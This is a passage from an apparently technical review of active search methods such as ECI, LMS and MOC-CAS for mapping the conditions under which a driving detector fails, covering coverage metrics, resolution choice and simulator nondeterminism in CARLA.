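Suppose the detector fails everywhere from 0 to 0.60. Search A runs ten tests at 0.10, 0.11 and so on up to 0.19. Search B runs three tests at 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, and its other seven between 0.70 and 1.

| | Positive samples | Fill distance | Share of region covered, $\delta = 0.1$ |
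|---|---|---|---|
| Search A | 10 | 0.41 | 48% |
| Search B | 3 | 0.10 | 100% |

Every test in search A finds a failure, but an engineer would learn nothing from them about the condition at 0.50. Search B maps the whole region, even though most of its tests find no failure. Search A would rank higher if the searches were compared only by the number of failures found.

Malkomes and colleagues call the share in the last column coverage recall, which is the covered volume divided by the volume of $F$. *Multi-Objective Coverage via Constraint Active Search* adds a measure of speed, the running count of positives summed over all rounds, which is larger when a search finds them early. Like the plain count, this sum doesn't show whether the positives are spread out or clustered.

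Computing fill distance or recall requires knowing the true region. Researchers can estimate that region for a benchmark, but a tester can't do so for an unfamiliar detector. Malkomes and colleagues list the lack of practical measures as an open problem.

### The 2021 experiments

Malkomes and colleagues compared ECI with six other methods on eleven problems, none of them about driving. Besides random search, the rivals included one-step active search, which always tests the candidate most likely to be a hit, and a form of Bayesian optimisation that optimises under constraints. Two more rivals aimed at the edge of the region. The "straddle" rule, from work on tracing such edges, uses the score

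$$1.96\,\sigma(x) - |\mu(x) - \tau|,$$

which is high where the prediction is uncertain or close to the threshold. The entropy rule picks the candidate whose result, hit or miss, is closest to a coin toss. The last rival multiplied the chance of a hit by the uncertainty of the predicted scores, to find informative points inside the region.

Applying four of these rules to the toy example with the low sun brings out how they differ. The tester there had found a bad failure at 5° and a good result at 25°. For $\delta = 5°$, the scores are:

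| Sun height | Chance of failure | Entropy (bits) | Straddle | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 99% | 0.07 | −0.03 | 4.1° |
| 15° | 52% | 1.00 | 0.23 | 5.1° |
| 45° | 25% | 0.81 | 0.25 | 2.4° |

One-step active search picks 10°, next to the known failure. The straddle rule picks 45°, where the surrogate is most uncertain. The entropy rule picks 15° because the test there is about equally likely to pass or fail. ECI also picks 15°, because the ball from 10° to 20° is entirely uncovered and the surrogate predicts failures in about half of it, whereas half of the ball around 10° is already covered.

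The nanocone glass was one of the test problems. The search varied four dimensions of the structure, with $\delta$ set to 35 nanometres and limits on two kinds of reflection. These are the averages over 20 repetitions:

| Method | Fill distance | Positive samples | Coverage recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 34.92 | 56.00 | 1.00 |
| Straddle | 79.30 | 21.10 | 0.43 |
| Entropy | 92.37 | 106.05 | 0.89 |
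| Entropy inside the region | 102.01 | 121.40 | 0.98 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 107.84 | 121.95 | 0.82 |
| Random search | 108.22 | 22.40 | 0.42 |
| One-step active search | 211.86 | 156.75 | 0.60 |

One-step active search found nearly three times as many acceptable designs as ECI but had by far the worst fill distance, even worse than random search. ECI's fill distance was just under the resolution of 35, so every point of the region had a test within that distance, which fits its recall of 1.00. The method that uses entropy inside the region covered 98% of it with twice as many hits as ECI, but its fill distance of 102 means some acceptable designs lay about three times the resolution from any test. If the region were the conditions under which a detector fails, the missing 2% could be a separate weakness.

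ECI also had the best recall on the other three problems in the main results. On an engineering benchmark called RE33, it covered 73% of the region, compared with 25% for the next best method. On a problem of locating electrical activity in the brain, it covered 79% with only 8.3 hits on average, while one-step active search covered 50% with 31.2 hits. The most surprising result was on a fusion device with nine parameters, where ECI found 31.25 acceptable designs and one-step active search found only 12.80, even though one-step active search is designed to collect hits. It presumably narrowed its search too early to the area around the few hits it had found.

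Recall favours ECI because its numerator is the quantity that ECI tries to increase. Fill distance is a somewhat more independent check, and ECI does well on it, but less consistently. ECI came third on RE33, with 0.27 against 0.24 for the best method, and only tied with random search on the brain problem. When the measure was progress along the Pareto frontier, Bayesian optimisation won on RE33 and the glass. Malkomes and colleagues recommend Bayesian optimisation for finding the best possible scores, and active search for finding rare items regardless of variety.

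### Looking only one step ahead

ECI scores each test as if it were the last. Malkomes and colleagues prove that this is the best policy when one test remains, but over a longer search it can cover less than is possible, even when the failure region is known. Suppose the region runs from 0 to 0.40, and the tester has two tests with $\delta = 0.1$. The first test adds 0.20 at any position from 0.10 to 0.30, so ECI may place it in the middle, at 0.20. The second test can then add only 0.10, for a total of 0.30. Tests at 0.10 and 0.30 would have covered the whole region.

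These losses are limited. When the region is known, a standard theorem guarantees that greedy selection covers at least 63% of the largest volume the same number of tests could cover. Malkomes and colleagues prove a similar bound for spread. ECI's fill distance is never more than four times the smallest possible, is eventually no more than twice, and shrinks to zero as the tests continue. Tie-breaking seems to keep the search going after it has covered the whole region. By then every candidate scores zero, so each new test goes to the point furthest from all earlier tests.

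But these guarantees assume that the failure region is fixed and known in advance, in which case the tester wouldn't need to search for it. When the region is unknown, the larger loss comes from ignoring what a test would reveal about other conditions. Suppose there are ten unrelated scenes, each with a 20% chance of failure, and ten fog scenes that have a 15% chance of all failing and otherwise all pass. No two scenes are close enough to share coverage, and the tester has ten runs. ECI runs the ten unrelated scenes because each is more likely to fail, and finds two failures on average. Starting with one fog scene is better. If it fails, the tester runs the other nine, which also fail. If it passes, the tester uses the remaining nine runs on unrelated scenes. The expected total is 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 9 × 0.2, or about three failures. Each of the ten fog failures adds to this total because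 they are all distinct, unlike the failures of the twin street scenes.

Li and colleagues saw a gap of this kind in a drug-discovery test, where the aim was to find active molecules from many structural families. A rule that always chose the largest expected gain in coverage found 2.00 new families on average, and a rule that also rewarded information found 9.75. The test measured coverage by number of families instead of volume, so the gap may differ in size for driving conditions.

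The other approach is to plan further ahead. Exact planning takes too much computation, but a program can estimate how many targets the remaining tests would find after each possible result. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) reports an experiment with a budget of 200 tests, in which the targets lay around the centre and the corners of a square. A rule that looked two steps ahead stayed at the centre and hardly ever reached a corner. A policy that considered the whole remaining budget explored the corners first, left many of the likely targets at the centre until the end, and found about 40 more targets than the two-step rule. On drug data, the program reduced the computation by discarding over 98% of the candidates in each round without scoring them in full.

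That policy counts the targets found, regardless of their variety. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) is closer to the tester's problem because its utility function favors finding different kinds of target. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best policy's value, so any practical method of planning ahead is a heuristic. Its policy simulates future tests and did well in experiments on real-world problems. However, the number of kinds of target must be specified in advance, and a tester usually doesn't know how many separate weaknesses a detector has.

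### Errors in the surrogate

Every failure chance in the ECI sum comes from the surrogate. If the surrogate puts the failure chance near zero in a stretch where the detector actually fails, ECI will assign that stretch almost no value and the search may never test there. In the 2021 experiments, Malkomes and colleagues fixed in advance how quickly similarity decays with distance, so the results give little evidence of how ECI performs when software has to estimate that rate from a dozen tests.

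Passed tests make this worse, as the failing stretch between 0.24 and 0.28 showed. After the pass at 0.20, ECI gives that stretch no value, even if the surrogate later predicts failures there. One remedy is to subtract only the balls around failures. A pass then lowers the value of nearby tests only as far as it lowers the surrogate's predictions, though the search may spend more runs checking conditions near a pass.

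Diaz, Cerro and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Active Search on Parameter Space*, ran into a related problem when they used ECI in particle physics. They started with a large radius to locate the region roughly, then shrank it steadily to fill in the details. On a test function with two parameters, the search densely covered most of the acceptable region, but in one of the three runs they plotted, it never found a small separate piece. They note that pieces missed in the early, coarse phase are likely to stay missed. In their physics application, they looked for settings of a theory that would explain three unexpected signals at once, found none, and took this as a sign that the theory can't explain all three. The empty result is some evidence for that, but weaker than it would be if the method reliably found small regions.

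*Multi-Objective Coverage via Constraint Active Search* uses a more optimistic rule, which reduces the danger of dismissing unexplored conditions. The rule raises each predicted score by an amount that increases with its uncertainty, then checks whether the result passes the threshold. In the toy example, the prediction at 45° was 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Adding one standard deviation gives 0.57, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the rule treats the test as a hit and gives it full credit for any new coverage, while ECI weights that coverage by about 25%. The search therefore explores more, but it also uses more runs on conditions where the detector works. The rule doesn't help when the surrogate is wrong but reports little uncertainty, because the predicted score then barely changes.

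### More conditions, more tests

Adding conditions makes the volume to cover grow very fast. With three conditions scaled from 0 to 1 and $\delta = 0.1$, a hundred tests can cover at most 42% of the parameter space. With eight conditions, they can cover about 0.0004%. ECI only needs to cover the failure region, which may be much smaller than the whole space. The fusion problem is encouraging because ECI covered 65% of the acceptable region with nine parameters, though at a generous resolution of 0.5. But if a detector fails across a large part of an eight-dimensional space, no choice of tests will cover much of that part at a fine resolution.

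The computation also slows down as tests accumulate, because the program compares each sampled point with every earlier test. According to Diaz and colleagues, this is manageable for the few hundred tests that ECI was designed for, but it became a burden in their search, which ran to thousands. They switched to an optimiser that needs less computation and uses its earlier evaluations of ECI to choose which candidates to try next. The sharp edges of the balls also make it harder for an optimiser to follow a slope towards better candidates. *Multi-Objective Coverage via Constraint Active Search* replaces the balls and the pass-or-fail threshold with smooth curves, which gives an approximate score whose slope can be computed exactly.

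ECI also picks one test at a time, which wastes time when many machines could run tests in parallel. Diaz and colleagues instead drew a batch of 30 candidates at random in each round, strongly favoring high scores, with the top candidate four times as likely to be drawn as the second. The theory had eight adjustable parameters, and each evaluation took two minutes or more. Of 3,240 evaluations, about half (1,636) met all the constraints. Metropolis–Hastings, a standard random-walk method, found 25 with the same budget.

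That is a large improvement in hits, but Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may not be entirely fair, because the random walk is meant for long runs that sample a whole distribution. They also tracked the number of hits, not the fill distance. By the end of the search, the radius was about a millionth of the parameters' starting scale, so small that almost any two settings counted as different. A high number of hits is therefore little evidence that the hits were spread out.

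Drawing a batch from one list of scores can also produce near-duplicates, because the program computes each score without accounting for the other tests in the batch. In parameter space, a test's ball is in the same place whether the detector passes or fails, so the program can partly fix this by adding the first test's ball to the covered set immediately and recomputing the scores before it chooses the second. This keeps the thirty machines from all simulating the same low sun, although the failure chances will be slightly out of date until the results come in.

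## Should the search cover the test conditions or the failure measurements?

A tester can measure covered volume in the space of test conditions or the space of failure measurements. ECI draws its balls around test conditions, so it rewards failures under conditions unlike those already tested. If the tester instead draws the balls around the measured scores, a failure counts as new when its scores differ from those of earlier failures, whatever conditions produced it. Given the same data, the two kinds of search can choose quite different tests.

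### Many conditions, one score

Suppose the only condition is the distance to a pedestrian at dusk. The detector misses the pedestrian in 10% of frames at distances up to 30 metres. This share rises linearly to 90% at 40 metres and stays there up to 80 metres, the longest distance available. The share is the test's score, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as a failure, so the detector fails from 35 metres onwards. The resolution is 5 metres for distances and 0.1 for scores. The tester has run one test, at 40 metres, and we assume the surrogate's predictions are exactly right.

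| Next test | Score | New failing distances covered | New failing scores covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 metres | 0.58 | none | 0.18 |
| 60 metres | 0.90 | 10 metres | none |

A search that covers conditions selects 60 metres, while one that covers scores selects 36 metres. The first can cover the whole failing range with five tests, at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 metres, and all five return a score of 0.90. The second can cover every score from 0.5 to 1 with three tests, at 36, 37.5 and 40 metres, after which testing beyond 40 metres would add no new scores.

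Each search misses something an engineer might need. The detector may be failing at 40 metres because of the poor light and at 70 metres because the pedestrian is only a few pixels tall. Both failures get the same score, so the second search treats the one at 70 metres as a repeat. The first search finds no partial failures, such as a pedestrian missed in 60% of frames, where it is least clear whether the tracking software can follow the pedestrian through the missed frames.

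*Multi-Objective Coverage via Constraint Active Search* argues for covering scores because chemically different molecules often have nearly identical measured properties, and a chemist who selects molecules by those properties gains little from another one with the same profile. But an engineer looking for the causes of failures learns something new when a different cause produces a score already seen.

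### A small change with a large effect

In a second example, the test condition is the position of a parked truck on a scale from 0 to 1. Each test gives two scores, the share of frames in which the detector misses a pedestrian and the share in which it misses a car, and a scene fails if either score reaches 0.5. The resolution is 0.1 for both the truck's position and the scores. At positions up to 0.52, the truck's shadow falls on the pedestrian, and the pedestrian score is 0.80 and the car score is 0.10. Beyond 0.52, the shadow falls on the car and the two scores are swapped. The tester has run one test, at 0.50.

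Covering conditions favours a test at 0.25, which would add 0.20 to the covered conditions, while a test at 0.54 would add only 0.04. Covering scores favours 0.54, because the scores there are 0.99 away from those at 0.50, almost ten times the resolution, and the scores at 0.25 are the same as before.

The second rule would choose this way if it had the actual scores, but it has only the surrogate's predictions. A Gaussian process assumes that similar conditions give similar scores, so after one test at 0.50 it will predict roughly 0.80 and 0.10 at 0.54, with little uncertainty. The search will then assign almost no value to the test that would have revealed the second weakness. If a later test at 0.70 returns 0.10 and 0.80, the surrogate will predict scores between the two results, such as 0.60 and 0.30. The detector never produces those scores, and the search may waste several runs looking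 for them.

### What the tester knows beforehand

When the search covers conditions, the tester knows where each new ball will be but has to predict which part of it fails. When the search covers scores, the tester has defined the target $S$ but has to predict where in it the new ball will land. With $Y$ for the outcomes measured so far, the expected gain from a test at $x$ is

$$\alpha(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \mid x}\Big[\text{Vol}\big((N_\delta(y) \cap S) \setminus N_\delta(Y)\big)\Big].$$

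The program draws possible scores for $x$ from the surrogate, measures the new volume for each draw, and averages these volumes. ECI uses the chance of failure at many points around $x$, while this rule uses the full range of predicted scores at $x$ alone.

Knowing $S$ helps the tester plan. If both scores run from 0 to 1 and both must reach 0.5, $S$ has an area of 0.25. A disc of radius 0.1 has an area of 0.031, so covering $S$ will take at least eight tests, and more in practice because discs leave gaps unless they overlap. The tester can also report the share of $S$ covered so far. Li and colleagues' objective uses this by penalising the part of $S$ that would remain uncovered after a test. The tester can't compute the equivalent share for an unknown failure region in parameter space.

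The known volume can be misleading, though, because $S$ may contain outcomes the detector never produces. Suppose the detector never misses the car in more than 70% of frames. A search that found every possible kind of failure would then cover only between 40% and 60% of $S$, depending on how far the balls extend beyond the possible outcomes. The tester couldn't tell from the coverage figure alone whether the search had found everything or stopped too early.

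Passed tests are less of a problem when the search covers scores. The ball around a pass at 0.20 lies entirely outside $S$, so it doesn't mark any failures as covered, whereas under ECI a pass can make the search miss a failing stretch next to it. Running tests in parallel is harder when the search covers scores, because the program has to predict where the first test's ball will be until the result comes in.

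### Keeping outcomes apart

Lee and colleagues developed the earlier of the two main methods for covering outcomes. Their acquisition function, the likelihood of metric satisfaction (LMS), is the probability that a test's outcome will fall in the target set and at least $\delta$ away from every earlier outcome:

$$\text{LMS}(x) = \Pr\big(y \in S \ \text{ and } \ d(y, y') \ge \delta \ \text{ for all } y' \in Y\big).$$

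The program draws many possible outcomes from the surrogate and calculates the share that meet both conditions. Unlike covered volume, LMS gives each outcome either full credit or none, so an outcome just outside an earlier ball earns full credit even though much of its own ball overlaps the earlier one.

Lee and colleagues point out that even with perfect predictions, a large part of the parameter space may map to a small cluster of outcomes, as the distances from 40 to 80 metres do. Most tests spread evenly over the conditions will then produce outcomes in that cluster.

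The scale of the scores is also a problem. A tester sets the range of each condition but often doesn't know the range of a score in advance. If one score is a share of frames and another is a count of missed frames that can reach several hundred, the second will dominate any unscaled distance between outcomes. The paper's remedy is to rescale each score after every test so that the outcomes seen so far span a length of 1. But one extreme result can then shrink all the other distances, so failures that counted as different may now count as duplicates.

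They compared LMS with ECI, random search and Bayesian optimisation on a simple synthetic problem, the engineering benchmark RE33 and a nuclear fusion simulation, with 30, 50 and 100 tests. Each cell gives the median fill distance between outcomes over ten trials (smaller is better), then the number of acceptable designs found.

| Method | Synthetic | RE33 | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS | 2.61 / 21 | 1.50 / 33 | 30.79 / 20 |
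| ECI | 4.84 / 20 | 10.01 / 45 | 32.66 / 32 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 11.4 / 27 | 2.53 / 32 | 31.31 / 30 |
| Random search | 4.31 / 2 | 7.18 / 5 | 37.62 / 7 |

Spreading tests over the conditions doesn't guarantee a spread of outcomes. The clearest case is RE33, where ECI found acceptable designs in 45 of its 50 tests, but their outcomes left a larger gap than those of the five acceptable designs that random search found.

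On the fusion problem, LMS was barely ahead of ECI on fill distance, but none of its designs had another within the resolution, while ECI's designs averaged about 15 such neighbours each. ECI may have been at a disadvantage there because Lee and colleagues gave it a radius of 0.1, and a ball that small covers almost none of a nine-parameter space. The comparison also doesn't measure spread over the conditions, which is what ECI tries to achieve.

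Lee and colleagues also shrank the acceptable region in parameter space while keeping the target outcomes the same. LMS still found a varied set of outcomes, while random search did poorly. This is encouraging for testing detectors that fail only in a narrow range of conditions, although the test functions were smooth and had only two parameters.

### An optimistic version

In *Multi-Objective Coverage via Constraint Active Search*, Siam, Liu and Liu propose an algorithm called MOC-CAS, which replaces the average over possible outcomes with a single optimistic guess. For each score $i$, with threshold $\tau_i$, the guess is

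$$U_i(x) = \mu_i(x) + \kappa\,\sigma_i(x),$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of standard deviations to add. If any $U_i$ falls short of its threshold, the test scores zero. Otherwise its value is the new volume that a ball around the guess would cover:

$$\alpha(x) = \mathbb{1}\{U_i(x) \ge \tau_i \text{ for all } i\}\cdot \text{Vol}\big((N_\delta(U(x)) \cap S) \setminus N_\delta(Y)\big).$$

Ties go to the candidate whose guessed outcome is furthest from all earlier ones. A high score means a bad failure, so guessing optimistically means assuming the detector will fail badly.

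We can apply both methods to the toy low-sun example, where the tester had measured scores of 0.80 at 5° and 0.20 at 25°. The resolution is 0.1, and the figures come from the unrounded predictions.

| Sun height | LMS | MOC-CAS, $\kappa = 1$ | MOC-CAS, $\kappa = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 50% | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 15° | 47% | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 45° | 21% | 0.16 | 0.04 |

LMS picks 10°, next to the known failure, by a narrow margin because there is an even chance that the score there is at least 0.1 away from 0.80 and still a failure. With $\kappa = 1$, MOC-CAS picks 15°, where its estimated score is 0.63. With $\kappa = 2$, that estimate rises to 0.74, so most of the ball around it overlaps the one around 0.80, and MOC-CAS picks 10° instead. Raising $\kappa$ doesn't always increase exploration, because $\kappa$ changes the estimated score as well as whether a test passes the threshold.

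### Smoothing the edges

MOC-CAS smooths the sharp edges of this formula in three steps:

1. It replaces the new ball with a bell curve of the same total weight, centred on the guess $U$.
2. It replaces the pass-or-fail test with a gradual one, $p(U) = \prod_i \Phi\big((U_i - \tau_i)/\lambda\big)$, where a larger $\lambda$ makes the transition softer.
3. It replaces the covered region with a sum of bell curves around the earlier outcomes $y_s$.

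With $m$ scores and $V$ for the volume of a ball, the result is

$$\tilde\alpha(x) = V\,p(U)\left[1 - \sum_s (4\pi\delta^2)^{-m/2}\, e^{-\lVert U - y_s\rVert^2/4\delta^2}\right].$$

The program can compute this without random sampling, but the bracket can become negative. It should be close to 1 for a new outcome and 0 for a repeat, but with two scores and $\delta = 0.1$, the constant in front of the exponential is about 8, so an exact repeat gives about −7. The bracket is negative for any guess within 0.29 of an earlier outcome, nearly three times the resolution. Multiplying a negative bracket by $p(U)$ makes the rule prefer candidates that are less likely to be failures.

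Siam, Liu and Liu describe the sum as bounded, so the program they used may rescale it. A tester who adapts the formula could drop the constant and cap the sum at 1, so that a repeat gets a value of exactly zero.

### Results from drug discovery

All the experiments with MOC-CAS are in drug discovery rather than driving. The algorithm searched pools of a million molecules for ones that met thresholds on five scores, including how well they bind to a target protein, how soluble they are and how easy they are to make. Three of the four target proteins were related to cancer, and the fourth came from the virus that causes COVID-19. Each search had 20 random tests followed by 200 chosen by the algorithm, and the researchers repeated it four times.

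MOC-CAS had the best fill distance and found the most acceptable molecules on all four proteins. One-step active search, which always tests the likeliest hit, was usually second and came close on the virus protein. On one cancer protein, the average number of tests needed to find 50 acceptable molecules was:

| Method | Tests to reach 50 hits |
|---|---|
| MOC-CAS | 75.0 |
| One-step active search | 100.0 |
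| Bayesian optimisation with clustering | 152.5 |
| Random search | 171.2 |
| Straddle | not reached in 220 |

The researchers set the thresholds so that about 30% of the molecules in these pools counted as hits. At that rate, random search should need about 167 tests, close to the number it actually needed. If a detector fails in 1% of conditions, 220 random tests will find about two failures, which gives a surrogate much less to learn from.

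The surrogates also benefited from 200 random molecules that the researchers used before the search to estimate how quickly similarity decays with distance. A driving tester probably couldn't spare the time for this step, which would take more than eight days in a simulator that takes an hour per run.

The comparison also leaves out ECI. It shows that rewarding new outcomes can work better than pursuing the most likely hits, but not that covering outcomes is better than covering conditions. Lee and colleagues come closer to testing whether covering outcomes is better, though they measure success only by the outcomes.

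### Which decision the map is for

Covering conditions is the natural choice for a tester who wants to repair the detector, because engineers collect training images at particular sun heights and distances. Anyone writing a rule against driving in certain conditions also has to specify them. Malkomes and colleagues similarly argue that design methods based only on scores "may provide little actionable insight" if a manufacturer can't reproduce a chosen design exactly.

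The tester has to report the scores alongside the coverage. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026), a study of a pedestrian detector, states, "Coverage alone does not measure perception quality." Selecting video frames from high-risk groups of scenes raised the study's critical failure discovery rate from 34.0% under random sampling to 98.5%. The detector's recall also rose, from 4.5% to 12.7%, partly because the selected frames contained more pedestrians. The selected frames therefore look harder by discovery rate but easier by recall. Some of the rise in the discovery rate also comes from how the rate is defined, which depends on the same risk groups.

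Covering the range of failure measurements is more useful for decisions about the rest of the car. Suppose a team can run only twenty detector failures through a full simulation with the tracking software and the planner. Twenty failures with the same measurement would mostly repeat one experiment, while a set ranging from brief gaps in detection to complete misses would show how much the car can tolerate. Whether glare or darkness caused a particular gap matters little for this purpose.

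The choice also depends on how well the scores distinguish between failures. If the tester adds the missed pedestrian's height in pixels as a score, the failures at 40 and 70 metres get different scores, and a search over outcomes will look for both. But each extra score enlarges the target set, and the tester has to think of it before the search begins.

A tester can also reward both kinds of spread by treating two failures as duplicates only if their conditions and their scores are both close. In the example with the pedestrian at dusk, this takes six tests: two between 35 and 40 metres, where the score changes quickly, and four between 40 and 80. Covering conditions alone took five, and covering scores alone took three. This example needs few extra tests because the score changes quickly only over a short stretch. A detector whose scores swing up and down throughout the space would need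 more. Lee and colleagues list diversity in both spaces as future work, and Li and colleagues approach it by adding a reward for information to a rule that covers outcomes.

Some evidence from driving suggests that a search should target failures as well as cover a range of conditions. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) tested a planner on scenarios from nuPlan. A version of the method that rewarded only information covered many scenarios but found few failures, while one rival method kept sampling the same failures. The full method combined information with a term that targets failures, and grouped similar candidates to keep each batch varied. It beat all the rivals on both coverage and the number of failures found. The method covered types of scenario, not failure scores, so the study is better evidence for covering conditions while targeting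 failures than for covering both conditions and failure scores.

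## How fine a resolution should the search use?

The tester has to choose the resolution $\delta$ before the search starts, whether the search covers test conditions or failure scores. Malkomes and colleagues assume this is easy because most experiments have a known resolution below which differences don't matter, such as the accuracy of a simulation or the tolerance of a 3D printer. Li and colleagues also treat $\delta$ as known in their driving tests.

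A printer has a tolerance that somebody can measure. A detector test has no single equivalent, because four different things limit its resolution:

- **Variation between runs.** If the detector misses a pedestrian in 62% of frames on one run and in 66% on the next, with identical settings, a four-point difference between two scenes may mean nothing.
- **Rounding in the scores.** A share of ten images can only change in steps of 0.1. In Li and colleagues' CARLA test, which averages over six images, the steps are about 0.17.
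- **The precision of the conditions.** A simulator accepts a braking distance of 9.8 metres, but it checks the distance only once per time step. At a closing speed of 14 metres per second and 20 steps per second, the gap shrinks by 0.7 metres between checks, so settings of 9.8 and 10 metres can produce exactly the same run.
- **The differences engineers care about.** If a team collects training images in 5° bands of sun height, it has no use for a map accurate to half a degree.

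For scores, $\delta$ has a lower limit set by their variation and rounding. For conditions, the lower limit is set by the precision of the settings. The smallest difference that matters to the engineers is another lower limit in both cases. If $\delta$ is below any of these limits, the search distinguishes results that are practically the same.

Rounding also limits the coverage a search can reach. Suppose the target is every score from 0.5 to 1, the score moves in steps of 0.1, and $\delta$ is 0.03. Even a search that found all six possible scores would cover only 60% of the target, because the detector can't produce the scores in between.

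### Do simulators repeat themselves?

Simulators such as CARLA can give different results from the same settings, even when the random seed is fixed. They run on game engines, which split their work among many processor cores, and the order in which the cores finish can change from run to run. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and this kind of parallel work as sources of variation. Testers often fix the seed and assume that results will repeat, as Li and colleagues do in CARLA.

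Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues measured the effect by running six scenes at a T-junction in CARLA 1,000 times each (*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, 2021). The vehicles and pedestrians followed fixed waypoints. The figures below are the largest standard deviation in any road user's position at any moment.

| Scene | All runs | Before any collision, computer load up to 75% |
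|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A vehicle hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | practically zero | practically zero |

Researchers testing the CARLA simulator allowed a deviation of 1 cm between repeated runs. A tolerance of a metre couldn't separate a collision from a near miss, while a trillionth of a metre would flag harmless computational noise. CARLA met the 1 cm limit only when they discarded everything after a collision and kept the load on the processors at or below 75%. In one scene, a car that had no part in the collision began to deviate five seconds after it. Testers who run several simulations on one machine to save time may get less repeatable results because of the added load.

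Moving a pedestrian a few centimetres will rarely change a detection score. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sideways shift of 3 cm at 40 metres moves the pedestrian by 0.75 pixels in the image. That probably matters only if the detector's confidence is already near the cutoff.

The variation can grow much larger when the system under test drives the car, because a small difference in one image changes the steering, which changes the next image. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 standard CARLA scenarios with a driving system called TransFuser++ (*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*). All 220 differed between runs. When they repeated each scenario ten times, the number of safety violations varied between runs in 96 of them (43.6%). In 217 scenarios, the runs diverged within the first three sensor readings, so the main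 cause seems to be how the simulator sets up the scene.

They also report that the similarity between two CARLA runs fell below 10% after 12 seconds. Their measure multiplies together the similarities of every sensor reading and driving command so far, about 480 of them by then, so 10% corresponds to an average similarity of about 99.5%. The changes in outcome are stronger evidence that runs differ. These were mostly in collisions with other vehicles and in driving too slowly, while the number of red lights the car ran hardly varied. A tester therefore can't apply one repeatability figure for a simulator to every score.

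Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, distinguish two kinds of flakiness that matter for a search. Soft flakiness is the gap between the highest and lowest score over repeated runs of one test, and hard flakiness means the verdict changes between pass and fail. A test that scores 0.62 on one run and 0.66 on another is soft flaky, and it is also hard flaky if the threshold between pass and fail is 0.65. Across five combinations of simulator and driving system, scores varied notably in 4% to 68% of tests, and the verdict changed in 1% to 74%. In one CARLA example, the car avoided a bicycle on one run and hit it on another.

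Amini and colleagues then compared two random searches. One ran each test once, and the other ran each test several times and kept the worst result. The second search found 12 to 888 more failures, depending on the set-up. Keeping the worst of several runs is bound to raise the count, but the size of the increase suggests that running each test only once can miss many failures.

Most of this evidence comes from whole driving systems. A detector that only processes images from a scripted drive doesn't affect the next image, so its scores probably vary less. But its input can still vary. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) reports running every test five times because CARLA can produce different sensor data for the same state of the system. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA doesn't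 record how many pedestrians and other vehicles it managed to place, so two runs with the same settings might have unrecorded differences in traffic.

### When δ is too small

Suppose a test produces two scores, and repeated runs of the same scene scatter around their average in a bell curve, independently for each score, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that two runs of that one scene land at least $\delta$ apart is

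$$\Pr(\text{distance} \ge \delta) = e^{-\delta^2/4\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.03$, this gives 97% for $\delta = 0.01$, 50% for $\delta = 0.05$ and 6% for $\delta = 0.1$. At the finest resolution, $\delta = 0.01$, a search that covers scores could rerun one failing scene and at first record a new finding almost every time, which would raise its coverage without teaching the tester anything.

A search that covers conditions doesn't have this problem, because a rerun has exactly the same position in parameter space. Noise can still change whether a scene counts as a failure, though. If a scene's average score is 0.47 and the threshold is 0.5, noise with the same $\sigma$ makes it a failure in 16% of runs.

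A very small $\delta$ also changes which tests the search chooses. When the balls are tiny, almost no candidate's ball overlaps that of an earlier test, and the chance of failure hardly varies inside a ball. A candidate's ECI is then roughly the volume of its ball times the chance of failure at the centre. The volume is the same for every candidate, so the search picks the one most likely to produce a failure, as does one-step active search, which had by far the worst fill distance on the nanocone glass.

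### When δ is too large

A large $\delta$ can merge separate weaknesses. Suppose a detector fails when the sun is 2° to 6° above the horizon because of glare, and at 14° to 18° because of long shadows. With $\delta = 5°$, a test at 4° covers heights up to 9° and leaves the second range uncovered. With $\delta = 15°$, the same test covers everything up to 19°. The search then gives no credit for a test at 16°, and the tester may report full coverage after finding only the glare failures.

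If $\delta$ is so large that a few balls fill the parameter space, every further test has an ECI of zero. The tie-breaking rule then spreads the remaining tests evenly, regardless of where the failures are.

Malkomes and colleagues suggest that testers who don't know the right value of $\delta$ start with about 10% of the longest distance in the parameter space and reduce $\delta$ as the search goes on. This limits the damage from a bad first guess, but the search may never find a small failure region that it misses in the coarse phase, as happened in the test by Diaz and colleagues.

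### The number of tests a resolution requires

A ball of radius $\delta$ in $d$ dimensions has volume $V_d\,\delta^d$, where $V_2 = \pi$, $V_3 = 4\pi/3$ and $V_6 = \pi^3/6$. Even if no two balls overlapped and none stuck out of the target, covering a region $R$ would take at least

$$N \ge \frac{\text{Vol}(R)}{V_d\,\delta^d}$$

tests. The real number is higher, because the balls have to overlap. The last column below gives the size of a regular grid that is certain to cover the region.

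| Region to cover | δ | At least | Enough on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scores, both from 0.8 to 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 9 |
| Two scores, both from 0.8 to 1 | 0.01 | 128 | 225 |
| Three conditions, each from 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 239 | 729 |
| Six conditions, each from 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 193,510 | 4,826,809 |

For the scores, even the grid figure is too low, because the tester can't choose which scores a test will produce. At an hour per run, 239 tests take ten days and 193,510 take 22 years. Halving $\delta$ multiplies the lower bound by 4 with two scores, by 8 with three conditions and by 64 with six.

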